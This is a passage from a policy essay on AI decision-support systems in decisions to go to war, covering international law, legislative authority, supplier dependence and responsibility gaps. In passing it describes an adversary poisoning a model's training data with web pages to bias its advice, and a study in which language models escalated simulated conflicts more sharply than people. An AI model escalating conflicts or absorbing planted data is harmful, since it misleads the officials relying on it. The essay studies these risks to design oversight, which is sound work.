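A related problem arises in the ethics of war. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, discusses the principle that a state should not fight without a reasonable prospect of success. International law contains no such test, but any sensible cabinet would consider it, and a machine that predicts outcomes looks well suited to applying it. Renic concedes that humans also have a poor record of judging the prospect of success. Many experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022.

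He objects that success has no common scale. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, and a percentage means little until someone chooses between these aims. He adds that good software would have predicted NATO's swift military victory in Libya in 2011. It would have warned of the country's collapse only if someone had asked about it.

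Erskine uses the term "predicted permissibility" for what may happen when leaders overlook such limits. Judging whether a war is lawful involves guesses about an adversary's plans and the effects of using force or doing nothing, and careful people can reach different answers. A decision-support system may reduce this to one answer with a number attached. Leaders may then treat the number as a finding and stop considering other possibilities. Erskine expects this to make particular wars look more permissible than they are, and in time to weaken the international norms that restrain states.

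This is an argument about a likely effect, not an experimental result. False certainty helps the case for war more than the case for peace because the law starts from a prohibition on force, so a government needs certainty only when it wants an exception. Governments also buy warning systems to find threats, and developers may set them to risk false alarms rather than miss an attack. A confident forecast of peace might still stop a war, and Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, in another brief for Erskine, think AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis to recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear.

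Besides training for leaders, Erskine recommends building warnings about a system's limits into its design and adding "supplementary responsibilities of restraint" to the existing norms. These would cover whether, when and how a government may use such systems when deciding whether to go to war. In the border example, one such responsibility might be to read the strongest case for a military exercise before ordering a strike.

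### Three ways to start a war by mistake

Suppose the government strikes and then learns that the neighbour was only holding an exercise. On a strict reading of Article 51, it has broken the law, however careful it was, because no armed attack occurred. Deeks is more lenient in her brief for Erskine, where she thinks such an error is likely to be a wrongful act unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or the state has another recognised excuse. She admits that the law here is "nascent".

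Some state practice supports her standard. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that a mistake of this kind might not make a state legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. Investigators learned from recordings made by the ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, that the system had tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

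Deeks tests the standard on three scenarios in which State A has deployed armed underwater vehicles that can fire in self-defence without a human order.

- The vehicles malfunction. They take two of State B's warships, which are passing lawfully through A's waters, for attackers and sink them. A may escape responsibility if it built and tested the vehicles with reasonable care, but Deeks would make A prove it.
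- State B corrupts the data from which the vehicles learn, and they fire on a cruise ship and a naval centre belonging to State C. If B did this before A's tests, A is probably responsible, because reasonable tests would have revealed the problem. If B broke in later, past reasonable security, A has a better defence. B has at least interfered unlawfully with A, and may answer for the attack on C if it could foresee it.
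- A's vehicles use sonar to examine B's vehicles. B's vehicles jam the sonar, A's fire warning shots, and B's sink them. In 2015 the two states might have called this unforeseeable. Deeks thinks that both should now expect such encounters and test their systems against rival ones.

Deeks argues that a reasonable state would use enough good data, test its system under realistic conditions and review the system's legality. Before deployment, it would also demand very high confidence in the system's performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it and test it against an opposing system. If states think reasonableness requires less, she wants them to adopt a higher "abundance of caution" standard. She expects the same approach to apply when a decision-support system contributes to a mistaken use of force.

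In the border case, a minister who believed an attack was "almost certain" would have made an honest mistake. But the mistake would be hard to call reasonable if the government could have learned by asking one question that the chance was 4.5%. The state could not excuse itself by saying that the minister never saw the figure, since a reasonable state would have made sure the minister did.

Under Deeks's standard, whether a government's mistake about an armed attack was reasonable depends on how it reached its belief, so the test results and the log become evidence. Some lawyers would object that the jus ad bellum covers only whether an armed attack occurred or was imminent, not how a government came to believe it, and that AI therefore changes very little. This follows if states are strictly responsible for their mistakes, but not under Deeks's standard.

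The standard may also be too forgiving. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, on whose work Deeks draws, suggests it for on-the-spot defensive reactions, and a minister with 72 hours is not reacting on the spot. If governments could excuse a war by pointing to a well-tested forecast, they could begin wars more freely than the Charter was meant to allow. An oversight body would reduce this risk if it put its doubts in writing before the decision. The government could not later claim that it had no reason to doubt the forecast, though officials may resist written advice for that reason.

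### Targeting law and weapons reviews

If the government strikes, international humanitarian law applies to its choice of targets, whether or not it was right to use force. The principle of distinction requires the attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The principle of precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

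Proportionality means something different here than in the law on going to war. A commander weighs a single attack against its military advantage, while a government weighs the whole campaign against the purpose of self-defence. Roscini points out that a weapon can pass either test and fail the other. A recommendation marked "proportionate" is therefore useless until someone finds out which test the software applied.

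A score can also hide a legal decision. Roscini describes Lavender, an Israeli system that rates Palestinian men from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Somebody has to choose the score above which analysts will treat a man as a possible target. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on the protection of war victims that Israel has not joined, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, so the choice of threshold is a legal question as well as a technical one.

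The base-rate problem also applies here. If a system flags 95% of fighters and 2% of civilians in a town where 1 man in 100 is a fighter, only about 32% of the men it flags will be fighters. An armed force can at least discover this by checking a sample of the results, though the number of recommendations may leave little time to do so.

Article 36 of the same treaty requires member states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Reviewers can establish what a weapon does, how accurate it is and where its use would be unlawful. The treaty doesn't specify how reliable a system must be to pass.

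Decision-support software may escape such a review because it is not obviously a weapon or a method of warfare. Roscini notes that whether it counts as one can depend on how a force configures and uses the system, not only on the software itself. A program that ranks buildings for an analyst looks like office software, but it in effect chooses the targets if the analyst has a few seconds for each building and almost always agrees.

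A review before purchase may also miss later changes, such as the supplier updating the model or the integrators changing the threshold. Assaad and Williams, in their brief for Erskine, recommend identifying in advance the points in a system's life that should trigger a new risk assessment. They also suggest an independent regulator to check that experts carry out the assessments properly. An oversight body could similarly require a legal review whenever commanders will rely on a system's output to choose targets, whatever the supplier calls the product. For the border system, the review would also have to cover the law on going to war, which weapons reviews have seldom covered.

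National policies fill only part of the gap. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a program that only advises a minister falls outside the definition. The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, is broader. It covers AI across defence, including software that supports decisions, and requires officials to assess ethical risks and name people responsible for managing them. But it is a rule for the ministry's own staff and does not specify how good a forecast must be to justify a prime minister's decision to go to war.

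### Who has the authority to decide

Even a lawful strike may need approval that a minister cannot give. In the United States, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without a declaration. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Without approval from Congress, the forces must leave after 60 days, or up to 90 if they need more time to withdraw safely. Presidents have disputed parts of this law and read it narrowly.

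The German government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends armed forces on an armed mission abroad. In an emergency it can act first but must then ask for approval without delay, and the Bundestag can end the mission. The government's request must set out the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, capabilities, duration and cost. In Britain, the prime minister and cabinet can take the country to war without a vote. A convention has developed that the House of Commons should have a chance to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. The government decided against striking Syria after losing a vote in 2013, but joined strikes there in 2018 without holding one.

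The 72-hour warning would have different consequences in each country. The German government would have to choose between calling the Bundestag at once and declaring an emergency. A US president could strike and report two days later. A British prime minister could decide that there was no time for a debate. An oversight body should check the machine's deadline with particular care, because in Germany and Britain it could affect whether parliament has a say.

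A legislative vote is a weak check if the legislators have the wrong facts. On 4 August 1964, US sailors in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats. The commander at the scene soon cabled that many of the radar and sonar contacts looked doubtful and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. On 7 August, Congress authorised the use of force, with only two senators voting against. Historians, including one at the National Security Agency, have since concluded that the attack never happened.

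Members of Congress did not need to understand sonar. They needed to know that the evidence for the attack came mainly from instruments and intercepts, and that the man in charge had doubts. Besides AI's role and the system's error rate, legislators who vote on the border strike would need to know:

- which factual claims the case for war depends on, and which of these came only from software
- how likely the attack is after the alarm, and what prior the analysts assumed
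- what the system had no information about, such as diplomatic messages
- which other explanations and responses the government considered

Germany could add these points to what a request to the Bundestag must already cover. Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University argues in Erskine's report that technical transparency should not come at the expense of social and political transparency. A parliament could receive every test result without learning why the government prefers a strike to talks, so ministers would have to explain that themselves.

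Automated self-defence raises a different problem, because the legislature would have to give any approval before it knew the circumstances, and might do so only by funding the system. Deeks recommends that defence officials ask senior leaders for clear instructions on whether domestic law permits them to delegate the use of force to a machine, and under what standards. American law may allow a president to bypass Congress. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, partly because US forces faced little risk. An administration could make the same argument more plausibly about a fight between uncrewed vehicles. Congress could prevent this by stating that an attack by an autonomous system counts as hostilities even if no American is in danger.

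### International talks in 2026

In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The law therefore covers the design of a warning system as well as its use. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect views, with a focus on subjects other than autonomous weapons. This put decision support on the agenda, where it had mostly been absent. Erskine and her colleagues responded by submitting their recommendations on the resort to force.

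In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution that provided for informal exchanges between states in Geneva during 2026, which are not treaty negotiations. A separate group of government experts has worked for years on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Its mandate doesn't cover software that only advises people.

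Governments have also discussed military AI at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. The document that 61 states supported in Seoul in 2024 came from these summits. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration. The United States and China did not. The declaration affirms human responsibility and encourages testing, training and clear chains of command. It is not binding, and it does not set a standard of evidence for an AI warning that a state might cite to justify self-defence.

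## How AI ties together armed forces, government, law and industry

The law on the use of force applies to governments, but a government that relies on AI also relies on companies and on other parts of the state. In the border case, one firm trains the model, another runs the computers, an intelligence agency supplies the intercepts, and integrators set the threshold for an alarm. Any of them could change the warning without the minister knowing.

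A theory by the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) helps to describe these relationships. He saw modern society as a set of systems, each of which sorts the world by its own question. In the legal system, the question is whether something is lawful, and in the economy, it is whether somebody pays. Spreen (2023), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, treats the military as another such system, whose question is whether to use organised force to destroy an opponent's organised capacity for destruction.

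Structural coupling is a lasting link through which two such systems affect each other while each keeps its own rules. Spreen explains it through Luhmann's account of minds and communication. A conversation needs people who can hear and think, but their thoughts never enter it directly. A thought may prompt a remark, and the conversation continues from that remark. Institutions also affect each other indirectly. A contract for the border system creates duties for the ministry's lawyers and income for the supplier, and neither side has to adopt the other's way of thinking.

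An oversight body cannot make a company think like a defence ministry, but it can advise the ministry to change its contract with the company. To advise on institutional coupling, the body would first map such links. It would then work out who at the other end of each link can alter what the minister sees, and what the government could do if the link broke. It would also have to find out which side could manage without the other, because the word "coupling" does not show this.

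### Six links to examine

A government may have no contract with the company that trained the AI model it uses. In November 2024, according to Erskine and Miller, Anthropic made its Claude models available to US defence and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which it promotes for planning military and intelligence operations. In such arrangements, a promise from the seller may not bind the model's developer.

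The model's training data forms a second link, because it connects the government to whoever wrote the text. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) points out that an adversary could create millions of web pages telling readers never to attack a particular country, and a developer's software might collect them for training. Bias can also arise without an adversary if the text contains too much fiction or too much about wars that went well.

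The developer stays involved after delivery through updates. A new version of the underlying model may disrupt the adjustments that integrators made to the old one. Over time, developers may also train new models on decisions that earlier models influenced, and Müller and colleagues expect this to reduce the new models' quality.

Suppliers also restrict what customers may do with their models, and can quickly loosen or tighten those restrictions. Erskine and Miller describe three changes, all of which made military use easier. In January 2024, OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on developing weapons. In February 2025, Google removed its commitments not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Meta kept a military ban in its public terms but allowed partners to offer adapted versions under more permissive rules.

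Shared platforms link public bodies. Australia has committed A$8.5–11 billion to defence data and information technology, according to Turillazzi (2026), and its OneDefence Data Program is bringing fragmented data systems together. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) cover the department, two of its intelligence organisations, the armed forces and the submarine agency, but the Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts foreign communications, applies its own framework. If the border system were Australian and used the directorate's intercepts, one warning could depend on work done under two sets of rules.

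People who work for both the armed forces and industry also link the two. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir and OpenAI's head of product. Such people bring knowledge that the army lacks, but they may also have an interest in what it buys.

| Link | What the body would ask | What it might recommend |
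|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Can the government question the firm that trained the model, or only the seller? What still works when the contract ends? | Extend the access terms to every subcontractor. Require enough notice to test a replacement |
| Data supply | Which sources feed more than one system, and who could plant material in them? | Keep at least one source of intelligence that no shared system has processed |
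| Model updates | Who can change the model, and who learns of the change? | Allow only urgent security repairs during a crisis. Rerun past cases before switching versions |
| Use restrictions | Do the supplier's terms allow this use, and can the supplier change them alone? | Agree permitted uses in writing before deployment. Prepare a fallback for any use the supplier could withdraw |
| Shared platforms | Which agencies see the same output, and whose rules apply to it? | Agree minimum rules for any output that passes between agencies |
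| Seconded staff | Who pays them, and where will they work next? | Declare their interests. Keep them out of purchases from their own firms |

### Developers, integrators and users

The integrators, who may be project managers, lawyers, security specialists or engineers, provide most of these links. Müller and colleagues point out that developers often know little about war or diplomacy, while users, such as ministers, commanders and their advisers, often know little about software. Integrators have to understand both groups well enough to notice when they mean different things by a figure such as "95%".

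Ideally, integrators join before development begins and help decide what the system is for and which data it needs. They then test it, teach people to interpret its output, and plan how to shut it down if it fails. In practice they may have little authority. A minister or general can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants, so they may keep quiet about a problem. If an integrator wants the border display to show a military exercise as a second possible explanation, but the commander insists on a single forecast, the commander will probably win.

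Müller and colleagues cite some evidence that military users prefer simplicity. A 2003 report on a planning tool for the US military found that users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the more flexible method. Ordinary testing may not resolve such disagreements. A company can compare two designs by showing them to thousands of customers, but a system for decisions about war may have only a handful of senior users, who change when the government does.

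Users can also bypass the integrators. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed imminent strikes in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist, because one official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. Nobody broke the encryption, and Müller and colleagues regard this as a failure of integration, since the officials used a public app without anyone checking how it would work in that setting. They warn that leaders may do the same with a public chatbot if the approved system is too restrictive. An oversight body that recommends many safeguards should therefore ask whether busy people will put up with them.

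Their main remedy is ten "pillars", a checklist for all three groups to use from the first discussion of a system to its emergency plans. The first pillar asks whether the government should use AI for the task at all. Later ones cover matters such as data, documentation, feedback and politics. To show how the checklist works, they imagine a government adopting an off-the-shelf language model for decisions on the resort to force. They cite a 2024 study in which models sometimes escalated simulated conflicts suddenly and more than people did. Those models are now old, but the result is still a good reason to test new ones for the same behaviour.

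The imagined government could take several precautions:

- compare the model's output with military, political and legal doctrine, using a separate system
- require several people to verify the grounds for an attack independently
- limit how fast the state can act on the model's advice, so that two states' systems do not drive each other towards war
- give one office the means to switch off all use of the model
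- fit weapons used in a first attack with a way to abort it
- adopt a policy for compensating the victims of an unjustified attack

They also propose comparing the model's explanation with its internal reasoning, although nobody can yet read that reasoning reliably. They recommend that integrators receive compulsory training, hold regular discussions with users, and have contracts that recognise their role as senior and critical to safety.

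The researchers developed the checklist from their work on ethics in mathematics. They report using it in industry and teaching, but have not tested it on a real decision about war. Their proposals on status and contracts seem the most useful, since an integrator who understands the danger but fears dismissal gains little from another checklist. The oversight body could support these proposals by recording each time a user overruled an integrator on a safety matter, with both sides' reasons.

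### Two alarms from one model

An unnoticed link between suppliers can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose two agencies bought their border systems from different firms, and both systems raise an alarm on the same morning. Like the improved border system, each catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of quiet periods. An attack occurs in 1 period out of 1,000.

In a million periods, there would be 1,000 attacks and 999,000 quiet periods. The first system would flag 950 of the attacks and 19,980 of the quiet periods, so its alarm alone puts the chance of an attack at about 4.5%. If the second system's errors are independent, it will also flag about 902 of those 950 attacks, but only about 400 of the 19,980 false alarms. The chance of an attack after both alarms is then:

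902 / (902 + 400) ≈ 69%

Now suppose that both firms built their products on the same model and fed it the same data, so that the second system always agrees with the first. It will confirm all 950 correct alarms and all 19,980 false ones. The chance that an alarm is correct stays at about 4.5%, so the second alarm adds no information. In both cases, the minister would see two agencies, two product names and two warnings.

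Partial dependence also makes a second alarm much weaker evidence. If the second system still catches 95% of attacks but repeats 1 in 10 of the first system's false alarms, the chance of an attack when both systems warn of one falls from 69% to about 31%. That chance exceeds 50% only if the second system repeats fewer than about 4.5% of the first's false alarms.

The oversight body could first ask both firms which model they used, what data trained it and which sources feed it now. It should then run both systems on the same past quiet periods and count how often both raise a false alarm at the same time. This test matters even if the firms name different models, because two models may react to the same false social-media posts. Analysts will seldom have enough past cases to measure the overlap precisely. If they cannot show that the systems are reasonably independent, the minister's brief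 should treat the two alarms as one.

### Changes inside the organisation

AI may also change how a state works. Erskine and Davis, whose argument Erskine and Miller summarise, use the phrase "Borgs in the org" for AI that has spread through an organisation's procedures. The Borg are a species in *Star Trek* that is part living and part machine. Erskine and Davis do not mean a chatbot with a seat at the cabinet table, which ministers could send away. They mean software at so many stages of the work that nobody can easily separate it from the institution. They predict four changes:

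- AI would disrupt the way officials deliberate. Information would take new routes and bypass people who used to review it. Erskine and Davis accept that officials might repair this over time.
- It would obscure part of the decision from later inquiries.
- Automation bias would become institutional, both through procedures and as each level accepted the output of the level below.
- The state would become more conservative. Models learn from the past, so they may miss new circumstances or fail to suggest a response that nobody has tried.

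Erskine and Davis think these changes would weaken a state's ability to learn from its mistakes. After the Iraq inquiry, for example, British officials reviewed how information and advice reached ministers and how the government could adjust a failing strategy. A state that lost this ability would also respond less to foreign criticism of an unlawful war.

Erskine and Davis offer this argument about what is likely to happen as a starting point for research, and they have not measured the four changes in a government. The prediction about conservatism is the most open to doubt. A system that forecasts wars from old cases may well miss something new, but human staffs also plan from past wars, and a language model can produce unfamiliar options if asked. Good logs might even help a state learn.

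Spreen recalls Luhmann's early view that automation magnifies problems already present in an organisation. If that is right, the effects of AI software depend heavily on how well a ministry reviewed its decisions before buying it. The oversight body should therefore record how the ministry works before it adopts a system, so that later procedures can be compared with earlier ones.

### Company power

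Miah Hammond-Errey, an Australian researcher on technology and national security, is more concerned about who owns the systems. She uses the term "architectures of AI" for the infrastructure that now shapes security and sovereignty. In Erskine and Miller's summary, she argues that this infrastructure concentrates power in a few American technology companies. States that rely on these companies when deciding whether to use force could lose some autonomy.

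Erskine and Miller add that these companies can profit from fear of foreign rivals. OpenAI and Google have cited competition with China while lobbying for the right to train models on copyrighted work. A company that benefits from this fear has a conflict of interest if it also supplies the system that assesses danger. The conflict is a reason to test the system's false-alarm rate, though it does not show that any company has distorted a warning.

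Governments have long depended on private arms manufacturers but kept control of them. They can pass laws, cancel contracts and turn to other suppliers. But a manufacturer cannot usually change a tank after delivering it, whereas an AI company may be able to update a model, or withdraw it if it runs on the company's own computers. Smaller states are in a weaker position still, because a country such as Australia, if it relies on an American model, depends on the American government as well as the company.

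### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the United States had a public argument about who sets the limits on military AI. In July 2025 its Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms excluded the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. The department then pressed Anthropic to drop its exceptions.

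Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI can learn about people from data the government can buy. The department said it did not intend to use the models for either purpose, but objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could lawfully do.

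The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which could also stop defence contractors from using its models in their work for the department. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement also reflected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

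Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that it had probably retaliated unlawfully against the company for its public stance. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. As of mid-April, the company therefore remained shut out of new defence contracts, although other agencies could use its products. Both rulings were provisional, and neither court decided who should set the limits.

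Neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have covered the border system, because it advises a minister and does not fire anything. But if that system had used Claude, the order to stop using it would have given the integrators six months to install another model, choose a new alarm threshold and measure a new error rate, perhaps during a crisis. An oversight body should know in advance which warnings depend on a supplier that the government might lose, whichever side ends the relationship.

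The department had a reasonable democratic argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Anthropic could reply that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law has gaps, especially if the government interprets the law in secret. A legislature could answer both objections by setting the most important limits itself and applying them to every supplier. The oversight body could identify limits that exist only in a company's terms and advise the legislature which belong in law.

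## Who answers for a decision that AI has shaped

Suppose the government in the border case strikes the neighbour's missile bases that afternoon and kills 60 soldiers and 11 villagers. A day later it learns that the neighbour was only holding an exercise. Parliament asks who is responsible. That question has at least four meanings, and different people are responsible under each.

Everything that helped cause the strike is causally responsible for it, including the false alarm, the social-media posts that triggered the alarm and the analyst who wrote "almost certain". This kind of responsibility does not imply blame, since even fog can be causally responsible for a collision.

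A person is morally responsible for an action when they deserve blame or praise for it. Most philosophers think a person deserves blame only if they had some control over their action and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.

Under international law, the state that attacked may owe the victims' country compensation, depending on how the law treats honest mistakes. The International Criminal Court can try individuals for the crime of aggression, but only for a manifest violation of the UN Charter, and only if they were in a position to control or direct what the state did. The analyst was not in such a position, and a minister who honestly believed that an attack was coming would be hard to convict.

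Political responsibility is the duty to explain a decision to parliament and voters, and perhaps to lose office over it. A minister can bear it without being at fault. Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, resigned three days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982. The official inquiry later found no grounds for blaming the government for Argentina's decision to invade.

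All four meanings are what scholars call retrospective, because they concern something that has already happened. "Responsible" also has a prospective sense, which describes a duty that someone holds beforehand, as when a lifeguard is responsible for a beach. *Conceptualizing responsibility in world politics* (2024), which Sienknecht wrote with Antje Vetterlein, refines the retrospective sense. An oversight body can do more with the prospective one, because a government can assign duties, but not blame, before a crisis.

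### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, and he considered three candidates. The programmers cannot foresee what a learning weapon will do, and may have warned users of this. The commander does not control its choice of target. Punishing the weapon would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

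The general argument runs as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning system can foresee or control some of its outputs.
3. The system cannot bear moral responsibility itself.
4. Some harms result from those outputs.
5. Therefore, nobody is morally responsible for some harms.

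*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2022) maps the large literature on lethal autonomous weapons. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places this literature between "fatalists", who think that nothing can close the responsibility gap, and "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can cope with it.

The argument is harder to make about decision support, because a minister decides whether to strike after seeing the system's output. Sienknecht's version therefore adds the problem of many hands. The minister who made the final choice could not see how the system had reached its warning, and the people who knew parts of the system did not make that choice.

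The second premise is the weakest, because people can often find out how reliable a system is, even though nobody can foresee every alarm. A minister who decided on war by tossing a coin could not foresee how it would land, but would certainly be to blame for tossing it. The philosopher Seumas Miller similarly argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons need not make them morally unacceptable under some restricted conditions. In the border case, the record showed that fewer than 2% of alarms would be right in quiet times, so a minister who relied on the alarm without asking for such a figure could not use ignorance as an excuse.

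A gap in responsibility remains if nobody could have known how reliable the AI was, either. There may have been too few past wars to measure its reliability, or an adversary may have corrupted the data in a way that no reasonable test would detect. The strike would then be a tragedy for which nobody deserves blame, although the government would still owe an explanation.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish a gap in blame from three other gaps: in people's ability to explain a decision to those it affects, in citizens' ability to get an explanation from officials, and in people's awareness of their own duties. An institution can do a lot about these three even if it can do nothing about the gap in blame.

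### What proxy responsibility adds

Sienknecht accepts that the machine can't be responsible and looks for people around it who can be. Each relation of proxy responsibility therefore needs a person, a machine and something the machine decided.

The border system selects the images the analyst sees, ranks an attack above an exercise, and raises the alarm, but it does not decide on war. One person could hardly answer for all three steps. The head of the integration team could answer for the threshold and the display, the intelligence chief for passing on the alarm, and the minister for acting on it. In her 2024 article, Sienknecht places AI within the wider political, military and economic systems and looks for layers of responsibility among the people involved. She argues that the web of proxy relations must become denser as machines become more autonomous.

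If an underwater vehicle like those in Deeks's example can fire without an order, no minister approves the particular shot, so other people have to answer for the rules it follows, the decision to send it out and the means of recalling it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a "temporal displacement" gap, in which a commander who authorises a system in March can disclaim any knowledge of an attack it makes in June. The remedy is to treat the authorisation as the decision for which the commander answers. But that settles only responsibility between states, and does not require anyone to give the record of the authorisation to a legislature, an oversight body or the public.

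"Proxy responsibility" has another meaning in philosophy. Garcia-Godinez's *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) discusses people who act through others, such as a landlord who sells a house through an estate agent. A forecasting system, unlike an estate agent, cannot be at fault, so the human proxy in Sienknecht's account has nobody to share the blame with.

It is fair to hold a person responsible for a decision only if they have some knowledge and control. They should know what the model is for, how often it is wrong and what it leaves out, though they need not understand how it works. They should also be able to act on that knowledge by changing a setting, refusing to pass on an alarm or refusing to order a strike. This takes time, and a person who receives the record ten seconds before the decision has no time, knowledge or control, even if their job description makes them responsible.

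### Whether members of the oversight body answer for the war

In the abstract of a 2025 article, Sienknecht writes that the body "creates the preconditions necessary for attributing proxy responsibility to individuals". Erskine and Miller describe it as an advisory body that would create the structural conditions for "designated actors" to assume responsibility. On both accounts, the body makes it possible for people to bear responsibility, but neither account makes the body itself answerable for a war.

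But neither phrase identifies the individuals, who might include some of the body's own members, such as an integrator or a minister. A minister on the body would answer for ordering the strike because of their ministerial office, and an integrator would answer for the threshold because they had set it. Membership would add only responsibility for a share of the body's own work.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of overseeing AI that acts on its own, argues that an overseer already has a forward-looking obligation by holding the role. On this view, it is a mistake to design the oversight first and ask afterwards who is responsible if it fails. By this reasoning, the legal expert who reviewed the warning in the border case would answer for missing something that a competent reviewer would have noticed, but not for the minister's choice.

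### Who could have stopped the strike

Suppose, as a formal test, that a person is responsible for an outcome if and only if they could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else acted the same.

Three officials, A, B and C, decide on the strike by majority. Write 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against. The strike goes ahead if

A + B + C ≥ 2

All three vote in favour, so the total is 3. If A had voted against, the total would have been 2 and the strike would still have gone ahead. The same is true of B and C, so on this test none of them is responsible.

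If A has a veto, the strike needs A's approval as well as a majority. When all three approve, A could have stopped the strike alone, but B and C still could not have.

| Rule | Votes | Who alone could have prevented the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | All approve | Nobody |
| Majority of three | A and B approve, C refuses | A and B |
| Majority, and A has a veto | All approve | A |
| A decides alone | A approves | A |

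An adviser has no vote, so the formula includes nothing they do. With the officials' votes held fixed, an adviser without a veto could never have prevented the strike. This fits Sienknecht's account of an advisory body, whose members help make A answerable without becoming answerable for the strike themselves.

The veto fixes only half the problem. Suppose the threat was real, all three officials voted against mobilising, and the neighbour invaded. A could not have changed the decision alone, because one vote in favour isn't a majority and a veto can only block mobilisation. If A decided alone, A would be responsible whether the mistake was to act or to wait. But few democracies would want to give one official that much power just so that an inquiry can establish who was responsible.

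The test is also too lenient. Under it, two officials who outvote a third are both responsible, but three who agree are not responsible at all, so a minister could avoid responsibility by persuading a colleague to join in. Robin Cook resigned from the British cabinet in March 2003 over the planned invasion of Iraq, which went ahead days later. No single minister could have stopped it with a vote or a resignation, but that does not show that nobody was responsible.

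The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that avoids this result. They count the smallest number of other votes, k, that would have to change before a person's own vote became decisive, and set that person's degree of responsibility at 1/(k + 1). In the 3–0 vote, one other official would have to change sides before each official's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to change, so each voter has 1/6. If A has a veto and all three approve, A has 1 and the others have 1/2 each. The adviser still has 0. The exact fractions shouldn't be used to decide anyone's career, but the measure does assign some responsibility to each official who votes for the decision.

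### What changes when someone lacks information

Both tests assume that people know what their votes will do. Suppose A had a veto but believed that "95%" was the chance of an attack. A could have stopped the strike, but may have seen no reason to. A better test would also require that the person knew, or could reasonably have found out, enough to have a good reason to act differently.

This makes the record of the morning important. If the brief stated that no other source supported the 72-hour deadline, A could have used the veto and had reason to. If the brief left this out but A could have learned it by asking, A is responsible for not asking. If A did ask, and an official replied that several sources agreed, A is much less to blame, and the official must account for the false answer.

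Information also gives an adviser indirect control. Suppose a member of the oversight body knew that the alarm depended on unverified posts and kept quiet. The adviser could have prevented the strike by speaking only if A would have vetoed it on hearing this. An inquiry would have to guess what A would have done, and A has a strong incentive to insist that a warning would have led to a veto.

Under a duty to warn, the adviser answers for failing to report a serious doubt, so nobody has to guess whether the report would have stopped the strike. Once the adviser has reported the doubt, A can no longer claim not to have known about it. This is probably the most useful thing an advisory body could do about the responsibility gap, and it does not need a vote to do it.

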